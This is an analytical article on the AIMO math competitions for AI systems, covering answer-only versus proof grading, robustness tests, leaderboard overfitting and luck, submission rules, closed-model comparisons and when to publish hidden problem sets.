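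Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one, but extra attempts make the result worse when a particular mistake is more common. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, makes one tempting mistake 50% of the time, and scatters its other answers widely. With 20 attempts, the right answer almost certainly appears, but it wins the vote only about 15% of the time. With 100 attempts, it wins about 1% of the time.

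Nakago describes AIMO3 as "easy to guess, hard to verify". Factoring a large number is the opposite, because the factors are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. An answer of 32,193 to a counting problem has no such quick check, and confirming it may be as hard as solving the problem. During AIMO2, Rute suggested that a program could translate the problem and a guessed answer into Lean, try to prove the answer correct, and stop searching if it succeeded. Rute thought the competition's time limits might be too strict for this.

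The gap between the two measures makes guessing less of a worry. Twenty random guesses among 100,000 numbers would almost never include the right one, so the model's correct answers must come mostly from reasoning. But 47 is the most that perfect selection could achieve, and some of the successful attempts may have reached the right number through an unjustified step.

Nakago suggests letting programs in future competitions submit several answers, each with a stated confidence. A program that ranked the right answer second would then get some credit, and the final score would depend less on luck. Nakago also warns that the scoring would be harder to understand and that entrants could use the extra answers to extract information about the hidden problems from the leaderboard.

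### Right answers from bad reasoning

The main objection to checking only a number is that bad reasoning can produce the right one. In the forum thread that Rute started, a participant, RexWang, argued that the real challenge in the IMO is building a solid proof. RexWang cited an OpenAI model that reached the right answer to the first problem of IMO 2024 but skipped part of the argument.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises AIMO, partly agreed. He would happily give no points for a bare answer to a proof question, especially if the answer is a small number. In AIMO, however, "even getting the right answer is supposed to be hard", so a correct answer is worth something.

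This reply is convincing for the triangle problem, where nobody is likely to arrive at 751 without finding BE. It is weaker for another AIMO2 reference problem, which asks how many sequences satisfy a certain self-describing rule. The answer is 3. An olympiad contestant would have to prove that no fourth sequence exists, which is most of the difficulty, but a program gets full credit if it finds three and stops searching.

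Results from MathArena suggest that models can do much better on final answers than on proofs. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the contests they studied, yet models scored below 40% on the IMO 2025 proofs. The IMO is harder than most of those contests, so the format explains only part of the drop. Those scores are from 2025, and AI systems have since earned full marks on IMO problems.

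### Testing whether a correct answer survives a change

Altering a problem and checking whether a model still solves it is an easier way to test reasoning than reading a proof. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge does this with entries from AIMO3. Competitors receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still solve changed versions. They may examine the model's internals as well as its output.

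Requiring integer answers can cause problems when a problem's numbers are changed. The program that Štefánik and colleagues wrote for the triangle problem looks only for fractions with denominators below 1,000. For lengths of 109, 126 and 40, which satisfy the stated conditions, it would return a fraction close to the true value, and the official answer would be wrong. The organisers would need to discard such cases, or a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

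The results they have published so far come from other kinds of change. An appendix gives these examples, all on AIMO2 reference problems:

| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded (the triangle problem) | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edits that keep the answer the same | 70% | 20% |
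| Qwen3.5 | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Renamed variables or characters | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information added | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in a different setting | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | No longer solvable | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | No longer solvable | 100% | 10% |

The four tests of Qwen3.5 that start at 60% all use the same problem. None of those changes should matter to someone who understands the mathematics. The fall to 10% is hard to dismiss, but the smaller drops are less convincing. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version, and with so few attempts a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be chance. The researchers present these results as examples of drops, so the results don't show how often a change makes no difference.

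The last two rows instead measure whether a model recognizes an unsolvable problem. An expert removes a condition the problem needs, and the model should say that no answer exists. A model that invents an answer has a serious fault, but it may still have solved the original problem properly. Every AIMO problem has an answer, so a program built for the competition has no reason to consider that a problem might not have one.

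These failures have so far been difficult to predict from inside the model. In early trials on one small model, a simple classifier that read its internal activity was right 58% of the time and one based on signs of the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The competition's main phase ran until 25 October 2026, and Štefánik and colleagues have scheduled a workshop on the competition for 11 December.

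### The 2026 competition with graded proofs

In June 2026, AIMO Prize announced a proof competition that returns to the founding principle that experts should be able to grade the solutions. A lucky guess earns little because a grader can see that the argument is missing.

Having only six problems keeps the marking manageable. A hundred entries would produce 600 proofs, which would take about 100 hours to mark at ten minutes each. But six problems are a small sample of mathematics, and one that happens to suit a particular model could decide the ranking. Partial marks help separate entries, but experts can disagree about how many marks to give an incomplete proof, and whole-number answers avoid such disputes.

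The restriction to the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families excludes most of the open models that did well in earlier rounds, so the results won't be comparable with AIMO3. But it makes contamination easier to detect, because the developers of these families publish their training data as well as their models. If a proof looks suspiciously polished, the organisers can search the data for the problem or a similar one.

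The proof competition appears to have a winner already. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), lists Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of AIMO's "ProofPilot Prize". The notice does not say what the prize was for, but the prize's name and the date, 21 July, make it likely that it was for the proof competition.

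## Keeping problems hidden and separating public from private scores

AIMO keeps both sets of 50 problems secret. While the competition runs, it publishes only the scores on the first set, so "public" in "public leaderboard" refers to the scores, not the problems. ARC Prize calls the corresponding part of its own test "semi-private", which is a clearer name.

An AIMO entry goes through these steps:

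1. An entrant uploads a program, and Kaggle runs it on the 50 problems of the public leaderboard.
2. Kaggle tells the entrant how many answers were right, but not which ones.
3. The public leaderboard shows each team's best score so far.
4. The entrant changes the program and submits it again, as often as the rules allow.
5. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the scores on the other 50 problems, and these decide the prizes.

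Bönisch and Losaria (2025) point out in *Kaggle Chronicles* that a team can lead the public leaderboard for a month and still finish last. Private scores come from a second set of problems because entrants can tune a program to the set used for public scores without ever reading it.

### What entrants can learn from a score

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to climb a public leaderboard without attempting the task. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, an attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above half, and then submits the most common answer among them for each question. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance, so their majority answers are better than any one submission.

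Random guesses would get nowhere against AIMO3's 100,000 possible answers, but an entrant could adapt the trick. Suppose a program has two candidate answers to each of ten hard problems, and one of the two is always right. It chooses between them by an arbitrary rule about the wording, such as whether the letter "e" occurs an odd number of times. Any such rule gets about five of the ten right. An entrant who tries 40 rules, keeps the 15 or so that score above five and lets them vote will get about nine right. On the private set, the same program would be back to about five, because the rules have nothing to do with mathematics. (In practice, the attack would need more submissions, since the rest of the program's score also varies.)

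Honest teams do a milder version of this whenever they keep a change because the score went up. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an AIMO3 entry built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The original version averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. When Nitarach instructed the model to start by writing code, the entry scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34, for an average of 37.7. An entrant who had stopped after the first run would have kept a change that, if anything, lowered the score.

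An entrant could also use scores to get the text of the problems out of Kaggle. A program that can reliably solve 40 of them can be written to answer only some, so that its score encodes a number from 0 to 40. A score out of 50 carries less than six bits of information, so the 42 submissions that Nitarach made could carry less than 240 bits, or about 30 characters of ordinary text, which is too little to copy out one long problem.

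### How much Kaggle teams overfit

Entrants cannot tune their programs to the private score because they see it only after they can no longer make changes. If tuning to the public leaderboard were a serious problem on Kaggle, scores should be lower on the private set than on the public one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

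Bönisch and Losaria later found that a participant's score typically changes by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure includes both rises and falls, so part of the change is chance rather than overfitting.

One exception was the M5 competition, in which teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Many multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, because that fitted the public period and sales had risen every June for years. Sales did not rise as expected that June, so some of the top 100 teams fell far down the rankings, and teams that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Another exception was a brain tumour competition with only about 310 scans, where the scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions.

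AIMO's test is even smaller, with 50 problems in each set, so chance can change a score a lot even if nobody overfits.

### What a gap of three problems means

These are the public and private scores of the top five teams in AIMO2, with the prize for each place. The prize amounts come from 김 (2024), in *[Kaggle] AI MO*, a participant's copy of the competition page.

| Final place | Public score | Private score | Prize |
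|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 | $262,144 |
| 2 | 34 | 31 | $131,072 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | $65,536 |
| 4 | 25 | 29 | $32,768 |
| 5 | 25 | 29 | $16,384 |

Four of the top five teams did better on the private set than on the public set. This is limited evidence against overfitting because private scores determined the top five, so a team that did well in public and then badly in private wouldn't appear in the table.

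The top two teams would have finished in the opposite order on the public scores. A score can vary by several problems through chance alone. A program that solves 68% of problems of this kind would average 34 on a set of 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 (the square root of 50 × 0.68 × 0.32), so about a third of the time it would score below 31 or above 37.

Comparing two programs on the same problems removes some of this luck, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The gap between their scores depends only on the problems that one program solves and the other misses. Suppose the top two AIMO2 programs differed on 11 problems, with the winner solving seven of those and the runner-up four. If a coin toss had decided each of the 11, a gap of at least three would still occur 55% of the time. The private scores are therefore very weak evidence of which program was better, although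 first place was worth $131,072 more than second.

The gap of five between first place and fourth is somewhat better evidence, though still not strong. A larger test would help, but to halve the standard deviation as a share of the total, AIMO would have to write 200 private problems instead of 50, and each run would take about four times as long.

To reduce the role of luck, AIMO requires a high score on both the public and private sets for its largest prize. In AIMO1 and AIMO2, a team needed at least 47 out of 50 on each. A program that solves 90% of such problems would score at least 47 on one set about 25% of the time, but on both only about 6% of the time. Repeated submissions weaken this protection because a team that keeps trying will eventually get lucky on the public set.

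### Limits on submissions, connections and models

Several other rules protect the hidden problems or keep the contest fair.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Limited submissions | Choosing the luckiest of hundreds of runs, or working out answers from the scores |
| No internet access | Sending the problems out, or getting help from a closed model |
| Five hours on a GPU machine | Winning by paying for more computing time |
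| A cutoff date for models | Using a model whose training data includes problems that leaked during the competition |
| Publication of the winning code | Winning with a banned model or a concealed trick |

Submission limits and the internet ban work best together. Without internet access, the score is the only information that leaves Kaggle's machine, and submission limits cap how many scores a team receives.

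In AIMO2, good open models came out after the cutoff date, so the organisers amended the rules to let themselves approve later models case by case. According to the forum thread that Rute started, the amendment also covered models with nearly open licences, such as those that restrict use by companies with very many users. There were no exact criteria for approval.

With a strict cutoff, every team would have worked with the same generation of models, which would have kept AIMO2 closer to a contest of methods. But the results would have been out of date before the competition ended, given how much public scores rose after the organisers approved QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The risk of contamination was small, because a later model could have trained on the hidden problems only if they had leaked.

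The organisers' discretion over which models to approve can hurt entrants, though. A team may spend months improving an older model and then lose the advantage it gained when the organisers approve a better one. AIMO could keep most of the benefit of discretion by announcing its approval criteria and the final approval date in advance.

### Why erratic programs won AIMO3

A language model's output is partly random, so the same program can score differently each time it runs. In AIMO2, a participant in Rute's thread noted that a program with a score of 10 could get 13 to 15 on another submission. Nitarach ran one unchanged AIMO3 program 21 times, and its scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach estimates a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42 on a single run. Over 42 submissions, that gives a 91% chance of scoring that high at least once, and the public leaderboard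 would show the 42 rather than the average of 39.3.

Nitarach concludes that entrants should stop adjusting the model's instructions and submit the same program repeatedly, since each run is another chance at a high score. Resubmitting raises the public score without improving the program.

Nakago argues that luck also decided the private ranking, which differed greatly from the public one. The best program shared during AIMO3 was also erratic, and Nakago traces the variation mainly to how programs managed their time. A program receives the problems in random order and must answer each before receiving the next. It has five hours for 50 problems, an average of six minutes each, and no information about whether harder ones are coming.

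A cautious program spreads its time evenly, as Nitarach's did by dividing the remaining time equally among the remaining problems. An aggressive program answers after a few attempts when a problem seems easy and spends longer on problems of medium difficulty. It stops early on the hardest problems, relying on the chance that the right answer has turned up in the first few attempts. Nakago says the aggressive approach lowers the average score but makes very high scores more likely.

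Only very high scores win prizes, and many teams can submit programs whose scores vary widely. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit such a high-variance program, four will reach 45. This is about the result expected if each program averages 39 with a standard deviation of 2.7. A program that averages 41 with a standard deviation of 1.5 is clearly better, but it reaches 45 only about 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 200 high-variance programs reaches 45 is about 98%.

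A participant in the AIMO2 thread suggested averaging several runs, at least for the top few entries. In the example, averaging five runs would lower the typical best score among the 200 gamblers from about 46 to about 42. That is much closer to the careful program's 41, but the luckiest gambler would still tend to finish ahead. Rute pointed out that a team can also fix the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that every run gives the same answers and averaging has no effect.

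Nakago mainly proposes showing programs all the problems at the start. A program could then solve the easy ones first and divide the remaining time among the rest, which would remove much of the luck. It could also work on many problems at once, making better use of expensive hardware. This seems a better remedy than averaging because it rewards good planning and needs no extra runs.

### Running o3-preview on the hidden problems

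Kaggle's rules exclude closed models, so the leaderboards cannot show how far open models trail them. In March 2025, AIMO therefore ran o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed model o3, on the 50 public-leaderboard problems from AIMO2, using a protected machine to keep the problems from leaking. AIMO reported the results that September in *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

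| Model | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, lowest of three compute settings | 43 |
| o3-preview, middle setting | 46 |
| o3-preview, highest setting | 47 |
| o3-preview, highest setting, counting second-ranked answers | 50 |
| The two top open models, on better hardware than Kaggle's | 35 |

The last row matters because Kaggle's machines and time limit hold open models back. Better hardware seems to have made little difference, since the best public score on Kaggle was already 34. The gap between 35 and 47 is too large to be luck on the same problems. The scores for o3-preview's three settings are much closer together, so the test is weak evidence that extra computation helped it.

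Counting only their top-ranked answers, commercial models solved 47 of the 50 problems, the same number as all the AIMO2 teams combined. Nitarach says the models solved all 50, but that includes second-ranked answers. The figure of 47 is fairer because a Kaggle program gets only one answer per problem.

Using the public-leaderboard set was sensible because AIMO2 was still open, and a leak from the private set could have affected the prizes. A leak from the public set would have spoiled only the scores that teams used for feedback. AIMO could also be confident that o3-preview had not trained on the problems.

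### When to publish a hidden set

Outsiders still have to trust AIMO on results like these, which is MathArena's main complaint about private tests. Secrecy is easiest to justify while a competition is open, because a single leaked problem could decide a prize. Afterwards, the case for secrecy depends on whether AIMO has a further use for the problems.

AIMO can release some useful results without releasing the problems. Nitarach reports that the AIMO3 organisers gave open models up to 100 attempts at each hidden problem. gpt-oss-120b found the right answer to about 45.5 of the 50 private problems with 20 attempts (margin of error 43 to 48) and about 49 with 100 attempts. Only one problem across the public and private sets remained unsolved.

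The same analysis shows why a hidden test is useful. The organisers also ran Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, whose developers claim gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. It did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both hidden sets, however many attempts the two models had, so its reported success at the IMO did not carry over to problems that neither model could have been trained on.

These figures still come from AIMO alone. AIMO could make them easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the problems and answers before each competition. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about the problems, but once AIMO publishes them, anyone could confirm that it had not altered an answer after seeing the entries.

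AIMO should publish the public-leaderboard set first, because teams have tuned thousands of programs against it and, in AIMO2, a closed model has processed it. Before publishing it, AIMO could run the leading open and closed models on it one last time, so that later researchers have scores from before the problems could enter anyone's training data.

The private set is worth keeping hidden for longer if AIMO wants to compare new models with old winners. It becomes less useful once the best programs solve nearly all of it, and the AIMO3 winner's score of 46 out of 50 is already close to that point. AIMO also has reason to delay publishing 30 AIMO3 problems, because Štefánik and colleagues need them unpublished for their robustness tests.

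If AIMO suspects that some developers have obtained the problems, it should immediately stop using the set for rankings and publish it, because keeping it secret would protect only those developers' advantage.

The proof competition of June 2026 needs less secrecy because it has only six problems, so AIMO can write a new set each time. It also invited people to discuss the models' solutions live on Kaggle. This lets readers challenge a grader's decision or point out a flawed problem, which nobody outside AIMO can do for the 100 hidden problems of AIMO3.
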